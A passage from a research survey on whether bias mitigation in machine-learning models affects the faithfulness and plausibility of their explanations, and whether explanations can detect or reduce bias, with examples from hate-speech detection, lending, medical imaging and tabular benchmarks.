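| Rationale extraction, predictor on leftover words | 3.1 | 79.6 | 44.3 | 2.5 | 73.3 | 54.0 |
| Rationale extraction, predictor on weighted words | 3.0 | 82.9 | 50.7 | 0.8 | 74.5 | 50.9 |

On the biographies, spectral decoupling halved the gap between women's and men's scores, and the other four mitigation methods left it at 1.9 to 4.2 points. None of the five methods raised either explanation score. Rationale extraction raised agreement by 2 to 8 points on the court cases but lowered it on the biographies. The basic version of rationale extraction narrowed the gap slightly there, but only because women's scores fell a little more than men's.

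The court-case results are less clear than the gaps suggest. Spectral decoupling widened the gap from 0.2 to 2.9 points, but scores rose for both groups, from 83.1 to 84.2 for Eastern European cases and from 83.3 to 87.1 for the others. If fairness means how well the model serves the worse-off group, which Brandl and colleagues also reported, this model became fairer and both of its explanation scores rose slightly. The same is true of debiased focal loss.

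### Why these results do not prove independence

Most differences in fairness are too small to interpret. Brandl and colleagues trained each version five times from different random starting points, kept the three runs that did best on a validation set of 1,000 biographies, and averaged their results on a separate test set of 1,000. The task-only model had a gap of 2.0 points in favour of women on the test set, but 4.7 points in favour of men on the validation set. All five mitigation methods narrowed the gap on the validation set. Neutralisation, the worst of them on the test set, cut it to 1.0 points. A different sample of biographies could therefore have changed which methods seemed to work.

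The experiment also compared few models, nine on the biographies and eight on the court cases. With so few models, even if the measured correlation between fairness and explanation quality were zero, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between roughly −0.7 and 0.7. Noise in the measurements also tends to hide a real correlation. And since most of the methods barely changed fairness, the experiment was unlikely to show how a large change would affect explanations.

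Even a reliable correlation of zero between fairness and explanation quality would not prove that they are independent. Suppose half of all mitigation methods narrow a fairness gap by stopping a model from using misleading words, which also improves its explanations. Suppose the other half narrow it by distorting the model's internal representations, which makes its explanations worse. The correlation across all the methods could be zero, although each method has a predictable effect on explanations.

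The choice of measures also matters. Agreement with human rationales measures plausibility, and there is no strong reason to expect a fairer model to pick the same words as people. The faithfulness test checks whether the chosen words contain enough information for another model to make the prediction, not whether the trained model relied on them. This may be why rationale extraction scored worst on faithfulness, even though its predictor has access only to the selected words.

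The experiments do support a weaker conclusion, that better explanations do not always bring fairness. One clear counterexample is enough to show this, and basic rationale extraction on the court cases is a good candidate. It raised agreement by 8.3 points, well above the typical difference of less than one point between runs, but the average scores of both groups fell.

### Removing a model's knowledge of group membership

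Mitigation methods often aim to remove information about group membership from a model, but this does not always narrow performance gaps. To test how much each model still encoded about gender, Brandl and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict it from the model's internal representations of other biographies. The classifier was right 93% of the time for the task-only model and 65% after neutralisation. Yet the neutralised model had the largest gap between men and women on the test set. The other four methods made gender easier to predict, with the classifier right 96% to 98% of the time, and their gaps were smaller.

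Neutralisation worked much better when gender was the main misleading clue. In a separate experiment, Brandl and colleagues removed all male nurses and psychologists and all female surgeons, dentists and physicians from the training data. The task-only model then had a gap of 11.3 points and identified no male nurses in the test set. Neutralisation cut the gap to 0.4 and raised the F1 score for male nurses from 0 to 61.5. Spectral decoupling and debiased focal loss each cut the gap to 1.8 but still missed every male nurse, so the groups were more equal mainly because the model did badly on both groups.

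The explanations in this experiment showed that every model except the neutralised one used words such as "she" and "Mrs" as evidence that a woman was a nurse. When bias depends on words that a person can recognise, fairness and the content of explanations can be closely connected.

In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) explain why removing a model's bias about a group may not help members of that group. They distinguish association bias, such as a link inside a model between "woman" and "nurse", from differences in how well the model works for users from each group.

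In a thought experiment by Cabello and colleagues, people from the north, east, south and west of a country write messages, and a model classifies each message as positive, negative or neutral. Southerners use "northern" as a negative word, and northerners do not use it at all. If a developer removes the negative association, southerners' messages become harder to classify, and the model works no better for northerners. Removing the association would help northerners only if they used the word more than other people or in a different way. The paper cites research suggesting that people often talk more about other groups than their own. For instance, Democrats on Twitter mentioned the Republican party more than Republicans did.

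They then tested 13 language models. Three measures assessed how strongly each model linked "he" and "she" to 60 occupations. Two others compared how well the model predicted the words that men and women would use to fill a blank in a sentence. RoBERTa-base had one of the strongest gender associations on one measure but the smallest performance gap on another.

Cabello and colleagues deliberately published only the sign of each correlation, not its size. For one pair of measures, the scores in their tables imply a correlation of about −0.04. With 13 models, this is compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction. The models that scored as most biased also differed across the three measures of association, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The thought experiment shows that the two properties can be independent, but these data cannot establish how often they are.

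### How explanations change after fairness training

A stronger fairness intervention can change which features a model relies on. In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) trained four types of model on three datasets: urinary tract infections in young children, bleeding in patients taking blood thinners, and reoffending (COMPAS). They then retrained each model with the constraint that its error rates be similar for Black people and everyone else, and used SHAP to rank the features by importance before and after.

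The constraint narrowed the gaps. On the infection data, the larger of the two error-rate gaps was 0.29 to 0.54 before the constraint, depending on the model, and 0.03 to 0.16 after. On COMPAS, it was 0.31 to 0.40 before and 0.03 to 0.07 after. The feature rankings changed by different amounts. The table gives the correlation between each model's rankings before and after, where 1 means the order stayed the same.

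| Model | Infections | COMPAS | Bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The rankings changed least for logistic regression, the simplest model, and most for the neural network. They also changed more for some groups than for others. In the neural network for infections, the correlation was 0.57 for Black children and 0.75 for the others. On the bleeding data, the gaps were below 0.08 before any intervention, so the constraint had little to correct.

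Some of the changes are smaller than the paper's statistical tests suggest. Anderson and Visweswaran describe two rankings as significantly different when the correlation between them is not statistically significant. With only seven features, a correlation must be high to reach significance. They mark the random forest's ranking on the infection data as different, but a correlation of 0.93 among seven features means only that two pairs of neighbouring features swapped places. They also did not measure how much a ranking shifts when the same model is retrained without the constraint.

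The constraint made the neural network for infections fairer by making it nearly useless, with the share of cases it detected falling from 53% to about 1%.

If a model stops relying on race or a proxy for it, a faithful explanation has to change, so a changed ranking is not necessarily a worse explanation. The experiment shows that fairness training can affect the content of explanations, but it doesn't show whether they become more or less accurate.

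El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, measured faithfulness itself. They trained a legal language model on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with and without a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. The penalty pushes apart the model's representations of words with opposite meanings along two dimensions, warmth and competence, which one psychological theory uses to describe stereotypes. The theory is useful here because it covers many groups without a separate list of biased word pairs for each.

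The penalty did not make the predictions fairer. The average gap between ethnic groups in how often the model predicted an alleged violation was 0.119 without it and 0.117 with it. For gender, the gap rose from 0.149 to 0.156, which is within the normal variation between runs. But the explanations became less faithful. El Kacemi and colleagues masked all but the 5% of the text that SHAP ranked highest, which should change the predicted probability only slightly if the explanation is faithful. The average change was 0.128 without the penalty and 0.170 with it. It was larger with the penalty in all five training runs, and a second attribution method gave the same result.

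They then repeated the experiment with the words paired at random instead of by opposite meaning. Faithfulness fell by a similar amount, so the damage came from this type of penalty, not from anything specific to stereotypes. A second faithfulness measure, which removes the top-ranked words instead of keeping them, hardly changed.

The study identified groups by keywords in the documents, which for gender put 931 of the 1,000 test cases in one group and 69 in the other. The faithfulness test also relied on unnatural, mostly masked text. The experiment shows that an explanation can get worse while fairness stays the same, so a change in explanations is not evidence of a change in fairness. Its most important limitation is that fairness never changed, so, as El Kacemi and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show what happens to faithfulness when an intervention makes a model fairer.

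### Training for both at once

A developer can include both properties in the same objective if training for one doesn't reliably improve the other. In experiments on tabular data, joint training makes explanations more alike across groups than fairness training alone does. The evidence that it also makes outcomes fairer is weaker. These experiments measure whether explanations are similar or equally stable across groups. They don't measure whether the explanations are faithful or plausible, and explanations can be wrong in the same way for every group.

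Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, trained neural networks with FairX. Its objective adds prediction errors, the gap in error rates between groups, and a penalty for differences in explanations. To calculate the penalty, FairX explains each person's score twice, once by comparison with the average member of one group and once with the average member of the other. Each average includes only people with the same recorded outcome as that person. The penalty grows with the difference between the two sets of attributions.

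This penalty can also apply to a model that uses the same rule for every group. Suppose a bank scores everyone with the same weighted sum of income and savings, and group A has a higher average income than group B. An applicant's income adds less to her score when compared with group A's average than with group B's, so her two explanations differ. In effect, the penalty discourages the use of features whose averages differ between groups, which include proxies but can also include legitimate reasons for a decision.

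On four datasets, FairX reduced the difference in explanations by about two thirds or more, compared with a network trained only to predict. The error-rate gap in the table is the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

| Dataset | Error-rate gap, prediction only | Error-rate gap, FairX | Explanation difference, prediction only | Explanation difference, FairX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.333 | 0.120 | 0.190 | 0.066 |
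| COMPAS | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.034 |
| US income | 0.142 | 0.141 | 0.191 | 0.054 |
| Bank marketing | 0.076 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.057 |

Both improved substantially only on the German credit data, which cover just 1,000 people. On the income data, a method that targeted only error rates cut the error-rate gap to 0.061, with some loss of predictive performance. Across methods and datasets, models with larger error-rate gaps tended to have slightly larger explanation differences. The correlation was 0.24 overall, 0.38 on German credit and about zero on the income data.

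Popoola and Sheppard also removed parts of the objective to see what each contributed on COMPAS. Compared with training for prediction alone, adding the error-rate objective increased the explanation difference by 14%. Adding the explanation penalty reduced it by 6%, and adding both reduced it by 24%. This result comes closest to showing that joint training works where separate training fails, but the error-rate gap was 0.017 in all four versions, so the combination improved only the explanations.

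The prediction-only model had an explanation difference of 0.030 in this test but 0.193 in the main comparison on the same dataset. This discrepancy needs explaining because it is far larger than any effect in the test. The networks also scored 0.98 at separating reoffenders from others, where 1 is perfect, while Anderson and Visweswaran's models scored 0.82 on COMPAS data. This suggests that the inputs nearly revealed who reoffended, which would leave little unfairness to correct.

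El Kacemi and colleagues describe an earlier study by Yang and Howe in which training only for fairer outcomes also narrowed the differences between groups' explanations.

A second joint method searches for good settings without changing the training objective. *GESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) used an evolutionary algorithm to choose a neural network's learning rate, number of training passes and decision threshold. The goals were accurate predictions, similar selection rates and equally stable explanations. An explanation is stable if it changes little when someone slightly alters the input, for example by adding noise or replacing a few values with averages.

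On three of the four datasets, a much simpler method, logistic regression trained on reweighted data, had smaller gaps than the optimised network in both selection rates and the stability of explanations. On one set of school results, its selection gap was 0.08 against the network's 0.15 and its stability gap was 0.01 against 0.03, with almost the same accuracy score (0.92 against 0.94). The network's search did not include any bias mitigation method, which Popoola and Sheppard give as a reason for its weaker results on heavily biased data. The comparison still shows that a developer may get both kinds of equality more easily from a simple model and a standard correction.

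Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, extended the search to combinations of attributes, such as race and sex together, with better results. On the US income data, the largest gap in selection rates fell from 0.305 to 0.127 compared with an untreated network, the gap in the stability of explanations halved, and accuracy did not fall. The methods were then compared on three datasets, each split five ways. In 12 of the 15 comparisons, no rival method beat the joint search on all three of accuracy, error rates and stability. The next best method met this standard in 8. The test is lenient, since a model passes if it is the best on just one of the three measures. The published procedure also scores candidate models on the test data before choosing one, which inflates the method's results.

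The two aims still conflicted under the joint search, so someone had to decide how much each counted. On the German credit data, the settings with the smallest gap in selection rates (about 0.02) had a stability gap of 0.0007, while those with the smallest stability gap (0.0001) had a selection-rate gap of 0.11.

Methods that start with the explanations provide more encouraging evidence. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) tests two such methods on one synthetic and eight real datasets. Both identify the features behind unequal explanations and correct for them. They made explanations more similar across groups and outcomes fairer, but slightly reduced performance. Wang and colleagues similarly made hate-speech detectors fairer by penalising them during training for relying on words that identify a group.

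## Experiments that use explanations to find and reduce bias

A developer who learns that a hate-speech detector reacts to the word "Muslim" can use that information to flag predictions for review, choose between detectors, or retrain the detector so that it reacts less. Wang and colleagues tested all three uses. Explanations helped them find biased predictions and train less biased detectors, but were unreliable for choosing the fairest detector.

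### Measuring reliance on identity words

They used two collections of online comments, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, which label each comment as toxic or not. They selected comments that mention Black or white people, women or men, or Christians, Muslims or Jews, and left out those with slurs aimed at these groups, because a slur is a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic.

Two of the five detectors, BERT and RoBERTa, are encoder models, which convert a text into numbers for a classifier to use. Wang and colleagues trained these on labelled comments. The other three, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, are decoder models, which generate text. They answered yes or no when prompted to say whether a comment was toxic. Each detector also had versions with bias mitigation, such as balanced training data or an instruction not to rely on stereotypes.

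The study compared 16 variants of attribution methods, most of which belong to a few families:

- Occlusion removes a word and records how far the predicted probability moves. One variant ignores whether the probability went up or down.
- Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a word. There are hundreds of these numbers per word, so the method has to condense the results into one score. It can take their mean, which lets positive and negative values cancel, or their overall size (the L2 norm), which does not.
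- Attention methods use the weights with which the model combines information from different words.

The "sensitive token reliance" score is the attribution of the identity word in a comment, or the attribution with the largest absolute value if there are several identity words. Suppose a detector gives "My Muslim neighbours are so loud" a 62% probability of being toxic. Removing "Muslim" lowers the probability to 50%, so the reliance score under occlusion is 12 points. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" gives 48%, and replacing it with "Jewish" gives 54%. The individual unfairness is 11 points, the difference between the original 62% and the 51% average of the two swapped versions.

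The two numbers happen to be close here. If the detector reacted the same way to all three words, the reliance score would still be 12 points, but the individual unfairness would be zero.

### Flagging biased predictions

If explanations reveal biased predictions, comments with high reliance scores should also have high individual unfairness. Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two for each group and each predicted label, then averaged the absolute values. The table gives results for race on Civil Comments, before any bias mitigation. The deletion score comes from the usual faithfulness test, which deletes the words an explanation ranks highest. A higher score means a more faithful explanation.

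| Explanation method | Correlation, BERT | Deletion score, BERT | Correlation, Qwen3-4B | Deletion score, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring sign | 0.66 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 22.5 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 13.2 | 0.27 | 20.1 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 4.5 | 0.14 | 10.3 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 4.8 | 0.32 | 12.3 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 11.4 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 10.7 | 0.04 | 14.2 |
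| KernelSHAP (an approximation of SHAP) | 0.21 | 6.0 | 0.02 | 11.5 |

The best explanation methods found bias well on BERT and moderately well on Qwen3-4B. Occlusion and the L2 gradient methods did well across most detectors and types of bias, and in a smaller test on tweet sentiment. KernelSHAP did badly, although SHAP is among the best-known explanation methods.

A method's faithfulness did not reliably predict how well it found bias. On BERT, the method whose scores correlated most strongly with bias had one of the lowest faithfulness (deletion) scores. Across all 15 methods that work on BERT, the published figures imply a rank correlation of about zero between faithfulness and success at finding bias. On Qwen3-4B the correlation is about 0.56, so faithfulness may help somewhat there, but integrated gradients had the third-highest deletion score and found almost no bias. Wang and colleagues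 point out that faithfulness tests cover every word in a comment, while their reliance score covers only identity words. The tests also delete words, whereas individual unfairness is measured by swapping them.

They then compared explanations with the simpler approach of asking a language model whether a prediction was biased. The test used about 4,000 predictions that Qwen3-4B had made on comments about race. The judges were Qwen3-4B itself and a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. In a second version, the judge listed the five words that had most influenced the prediction, and the prediction counted as biased if the list included an identity word.

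| How predictions were flagged | Number flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, others | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half by gradient score (L2) | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-4B, asked about bias | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B, asked about bias | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 | 0.051 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 | 0.104 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 | 0.092 |

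The gradient score did much better than either judge. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 predictions, and these were less biased than the ones it didn't flag. Stronger models may be better judges.

The gradient score's correlation of 0.194 is modest for such a large difference in averages. One reason is that it reflects only whether a prediction is in the top half; the full score's correlation was 0.32. Another may be that most flagged predictions hardly change after a swap, while a few change a lot. If so, the score is better at ruling out unbiased predictions than at identifying biased ones.

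Part of the difference may come from the detector's confidence. When a detector is almost certain, small changes to a comment barely change its output, so the gradient and the individual unfairness can both be near zero whatever the comment is about. Wang and colleagues found that raw attributions worked better than normalised ones, which fits this explanation, but they did not test how well confidence alone would have performed.

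A more basic limitation is that the reliance score requires a list of identity words. A developer with a full list can swap the words and measure individual unfairness directly, as the study did to determine the right answers. The swap takes one extra run of the detector for each other group, while occlusion takes a run for every word, or about four seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B. Explanations are more useful when the list is incomplete. They found gender bias almost as well with only a handful of pronouns as with 222 words for each gender.

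In a small test, annotators looked at explanations for 48 comments and rated how much each prediction relied on racial bias. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with individual unfairness when they saw unsigned occlusion scores, but only 0.12 when they saw the explanations they found easiest to interpret. No group rated bias without explanations, so the test does not show how much the explanations helped.

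### Choosing the fairest detector

Wang and colleagues tested whether explanations can identify the fairest detector by comparing seven versions of each encoder model and four of each decoder model. They ranked the versions by their average reliance scores on a validation set of 200 to 500 comments, then checked the ranking against individual unfairness on separate test comments. For comparison, they also ranked the versions by individual unfairness measured directly on the validation set.

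No explanation method consistently matched the direct measurement, which correctly ranked all four versions of Qwen3-4B by fairness. Explanations were also worse at identifying the fairest version and often took more computing time.

Explanations can correctly rank one detector's predictions by bias but still mislead when used to compare detectors, because bias mitigation can change the scale of a detector's attributions. Suppose one detector's reliance scores run from 0.1 to 0.3 and another's from 1 to 3. Each set may rank its own detector's predictions correctly, but judged by average score, the second detector would look ten times as biased, even if swapping identity words changes its outputs less.

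Neither explanations nor fairness measured directly on the validation set did better than chance at predicting gaps between groups in accuracy or error rates on the test set. A few hundred comments are probably too few to estimate each group's error rates accurately.

### Training a detector to rely less on identity words

For the third use, Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, known as the loss:

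L = L_task + α L_debias

L_task measures errors in classifying comments, and L_debias is a penalty equal to the average attribution of the identity words. The number α sets the weight of this penalty. The researchers tried five values of α and kept the one that best balanced accuracy with fairness on the validation set.

The penalty consistently narrowed the gap in false negative rates (the share of toxic comments the detector misses) for race, gender and religion. It also reduced individual unfairness for race, the accuracy gap for gender, and all three group gaps for religion. But some measures got worse. The table shows results for race on BERT with two versions of a penalty based on integrated gradients. Lower numbers mean fairer results.

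| Measure, in percentage points | No penalty | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in false negative rates | 8.85 | 2.14 | 3.42 |
| Individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 2.90 |
| Gap in accuracy | 1.63 | 3.34 | 3.42 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 1.04 | 3.34 | 3.67 |

Accuracy fell only slightly, from 79.0% to between 77.7% and 78.6%. However, Wang and colleagues chose α separately for each measure, so different rows can describe different detectors. A company has to deploy one detector, which may not provide all the improvements.

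Training on extra copies of comments with the group words swapped widened the gap in false negative rates, but it reduced individual unfairness more, to an average of about 0.5 for race, compared with about 1.5 for one of the better gradient penalties. Combining a gradient penalty with rebalanced or swapped training data brought individual unfairness close to zero in several cases. The published comparison omits accuracy for these combinations. Accuracy matters here because a detector that gave every comment the same score would also have zero individual unfairness.

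Training a detector with a penalty on attributions could make its reliance on identity words harder to see without reducing it. To test this, Wang and colleagues repeated the first experiment on BERT detectors trained with penalties for race. Occlusion and most L2 gradient methods still found biased predictions. Attention methods became much worse at finding them, especially on detectors trained with an attention penalty. An auditor should therefore avoid relying on the explanation method that the developer used in training.

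### Why earlier results were less favourable

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, penalised neural networks for relying on a sensitive feature in four tabular datasets, including German credit records. The feature's attributions fell sharply, but fairness changed unpredictably, improving in some networks and worsening in others.

The penalty acted on the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in the feature. If the data record sex as 0 or 1, a network can be insensitive to tiny changes near both values and still give men and women different scores. The penalised networks predicted better than networks given a constant value for the feature, which suggests they still used it.

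Dimanov and colleagues wanted to show that a developer could conceal bias, so they chose a penalty strength that kept attributions low and predictions similar. Wang and colleagues chose theirs partly by measuring fairness, and think this explains their better results. If they are right, the penalty is useful only to a developer who also measures fairness directly.

In *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on language processing and found only a handful of papers that used explanations to investigate bias. Almost all were about hate speech, and several showed explanations for only a few examples. They argued that users given an explanation of a single prediction must still decide which predictions to examine and which biases to look for.

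The reliance score helps with choosing predictions, but a developer still has to know which words to list. Balkır and colleagues give the example of a detector that wrongly flags African American English, mainly because speakers have reclaimed certain slurs. Someone unfamiliar with this use may see the slur highlighted in an explanation and think it a good reason for the flag. Wang and colleagues could not have found this bias in their experiments because they excluded comments with slurs.

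### Results on medical images

*Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2026) applied an attribution penalty to models that classify skin lesions and detect glaucoma. Each model's score is a sum of contributions from internal features, so group differences in those contributions can cancel out. For example, among patients with the same diagnosis, one feature might raise women's average score by 0.30 relative to all patients and another might lower it by 0.25. The score then differs by only 0.05, although the differences in contributions total 0.55, ignoring their signs.

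Özbulak and colleagues added a penalty on the larger total to three existing methods that penalise unfair outputs. Across 960 trained models, the added penalty reduced the gap in error rates in all six comparisons, by 9.0% to 38.7%. The largest reduction was from 6.0 to 3.7 percentage points. A measure of accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points.

However, the comparison gives the combined methods an unfair advantage. Each combined method was tested with 25 settings and each existing method with only five, and the analysis picked the setting with the smallest gap on the test data. The extra settings could easily produce a smaller gap by chance. The penalty also acts on internal features that have no obvious meaning to a doctor, so it uses the mathematics of attribution without giving anyone an explanation.

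Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, tested whether explanations would reveal an accuracy gap in screening for diabetic eye disease. Their model detected 77% of cases among patients of Indian origin but only 54% among Caucasian patients. Yet maps of the areas the model relied on were very similar across five ethnic groups, scoring 0.89 to 0.92 on a scale where 1 means identical, so comparing them would not have alerted a hospital to the gap.

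This is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems, because Djoumessi and Berens used only images that the model had classified correctly. The maps therefore could not show what went wrong in the missed cases. The maps were also coarse, with each square covering 32 by 32 pixels, while the early signs of the disease are subtle.

### When suppressing a feature makes outcomes less fair

Balkır and colleagues likened suppressing identity words to the older practice of withholding protected attributes from a model, which often fails. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested the older practice in four policy settings. Removing the sensitive attribute reduced disparities somewhat in education crowdfunding and in predicting student outcomes. It had no effect in housing safety and made models for inmates' mental health slightly less fair.

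Removing a feature can do harm. Suppose that among loan applicants with otherwise identical records, 8% of women and 12% of men default. If there are equal numbers of women and men, a model that doesn't use gender predicts a 10% default risk for everyone, so women pay too much for their loans and men pay too little.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in about 80,000 loans from a US online lending platform whose model used neither race nor gender. The lender earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men, although its target returns were higher for men. It earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The platform had estimated race and gender from names and other information, because lenders are not allowed to collect them.

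The lender withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same information. The model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race and gender would correct both errors but violate US fair lending law. It would also tend to make loans cheaper for women and more expensive for Black borrowers. Whether that is fairer depends on whether fairness means accurate pricing or smaller differences between groups.

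Suppression can also remove a bias that was offsetting another one. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, trained models on tabular data with a penalty for giving similar people in different groups different attributions. This made outcomes fairer by removing bias that the model itself had introduced. But they also found that when a model favours a disadvantaged group enough to offset biased records, making it treat both groups alike brings back the gap those records cause.

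A high attribution for a demographic feature is therefore not enough reason to suppress that feature. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) describes credit default models that satisfied three standard fairness measures but, according to SHAP, relied heavily on age, education and marital status. The paper treats this reliance as hidden bias, but the attributions do not show whether these features were harming a group or helping to keep outcomes equal.

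Explaining the gap between groups is more informative than explaining the predictions. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) divides a measured gap among the features that contribute to it. On US census data, it traced part of the difference in income predictions between men and women to marital status, age and weekly working hours. A developer would still have to retrain the model without a feature to see whether the gap shrinks, because the new model might rely more on proxies for that feature.

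## How explanations can miss or hide discrimination

An explanation can correctly identify what a model uses without showing that one group fares worse. It can also be right about most applicants but wrong about many from a small group. Both can happen unintentionally.

### When a proxy carries the effect of ethnicity

Suppose a bank's model uses only income and postcode. It starts from a score of 0.4, then adds 0.2 for a high income and 0.2 for an address in the north of the city. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.7, so an applicant needs both. In group A, 80 of 100 applicants live in the north, compared with 20 of 100 in group B. In both groups, half of the applicants in the north have a high income, as do half of those who live elsewhere.

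| Income and district | Score | Decision | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, north | 0.8 | Approved | 40 | 10 |
| Low income, north | 0.6 | Refused | 40 | 10 |
| High income, south | 0.6 | Refused | 10 | 40 |
| Low income, south | 0.4 | Refused | 10 | 40 |

The bank approves 40% of group A and 10% of group B, although the two groups have the same incomes. The average score is 0.6. For a high earner in the south, SHAP attributes +0.10 to income and −0.10 to postcode. Ethnicity does not appear. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) note in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* that a feature left out of a model never gets a SHAP value. The explanation is faithful because the model does not use ethnicity.

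An analyst who knows each applicant's group can see the problem in the same attributions. The average attribution for postcode is +0.06 in group A and −0.06 in group B, while the average for income is zero in both. Postcode therefore accounts for the whole difference between the average scores, which are 0.66 in group A and 0.54 in group B.

Some versions of SHAP can give ethnicity a nonzero value even though the model never sees it. In the version that Popoola and Sheppard describe, an analyst can add ethnicity to the facts known about an applicant. Learning that an applicant belongs to group B lowers her expected score from 0.60 to 0.54, and then learning that she lives in the south lowers it to 0.50. If postcode comes first, the expected score falls to 0.50 and ethnicity adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives SHAP values of −0.03 for ethnicity and −0.07 for postcode. Ethnicity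 gets −0.03 because it helps predict the postcode, even though the model doesn't use ethnicity. An auditor therefore has to know which version of SHAP a company used before drawing conclusions from a SHAP value of zero for ethnicity.

### When a faithful summary is wrong about one group

A stand-in model that imitates an opaque one can have high fidelity overall and still misrepresent a small group. Suppose a stand-in matches a bank's model on 950 of 1,000 applicants. The other 50 could all be members of the small group whom the bank's model rejects and the stand-in approves.

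| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Approved by the real model | 480 (60%) | 40 (20%) | 520 |
| Approved by the stand-in | 480 (60%) | 90 (45%) | 570 |
| Same decision from both | 800 (100%) | 150 (75%) | 950 (95%) |

Someone who sees only the stand-in and its 95% fidelity would think the approval rates differ by 15 percentage points, when they differ by 40.

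Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues proved a general rule for such cases in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022). If each wrong approval by the stand-in counts as +1, each wrong refusal as −1 and each correct decision as 0, the stand-in misstates the gap in approval rates by exactly the difference between the two groups' averages. Here the averages are 50/200 = 0.25 for group B and 0 for group A, so the stand-in understates the gap by 25 percentage points.

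Wrong approvals and wrong refusals can cancel out in the approval rate. If the stand-in had wrongly approved 25 people in group B and wrongly refused another 25, its fidelity for the group would still be 75%, but it would show the correct approval rate of 20%. Equal fidelity across groups does not guarantee an accurate picture either. Suppose the stand-in wrongly refused 40 people in group A and wrongly approved 10 in group B. Its fidelity would be 95% in both groups, but it would show approval rates of 55% and 25%, a gap of 30 points instead of 40.

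### How much fidelity differs between groups

Balagopalan and colleagues also measured fidelity gaps on four real datasets covering US incomes, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a neural network, then explained both with four methods. LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time, while an additive model and a small decision tree imitate the whole model. The table gives the average difference in fidelity between groups for the neural networks, in percentage points.

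| Dataset and groups | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| US income, by sex | 20.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Bar exam, five racial groups | 12.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Deaths in intensive care, by sex | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending, by race | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

For logistic regression, no gap exceeded 4.5 points. SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because its attributions then add up exactly to the model's output. When the researchers limited the explanations to fewer features, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME. This matters because designers often shorten explanations to make them easier to read.

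The paper's introduction describes fidelity gaps of up to 7% between groups, but LIME's gap on the income data was almost three times that. LIME's errors on that data mostly cancelled out, however. The average signed error differed by only 0.8 points between men and women, so the explanations would have misstated the difference in average predictions by only that much. A large fidelity gap means that one group gets less reliable explanations, but not necessarily that the explanations conceal unequal outcomes.

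To narrow the gaps, Balagopalan and colleagues trained LIME's simple models twice, the second time with extra copies of the examples that the first attempt got wrong. For neural networks, this narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets and made no difference on the fourth, the reoffending data. The improvement was statistically significant only on the income data, where gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. For decision trees, they trained on equal numbers from each group, which mostly did not help.

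Making the underlying model fairer had mixed effects. The researchers retrained the neural network for the bar exam so that its predictions differed less by race. The decision tree's fidelity gap fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points when measured by how often the tree and the network made the same decision. When measured by how similarly they ranked people, the gap went from 5.8 to 7.0 points. The fairer network also predicted less accurately.

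A fair model can still have explanations that are better for some groups than for others. One logistic regression predicted deaths in intensive care at nearly the same rate for men and women, but the decision tree that imitated it to explain it had a gap of 8.1 points between the sexes on the ranking measure. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that such a difference can lead people to trust a model's predictions more for some groups than for others, so the groups don't benefit equally.

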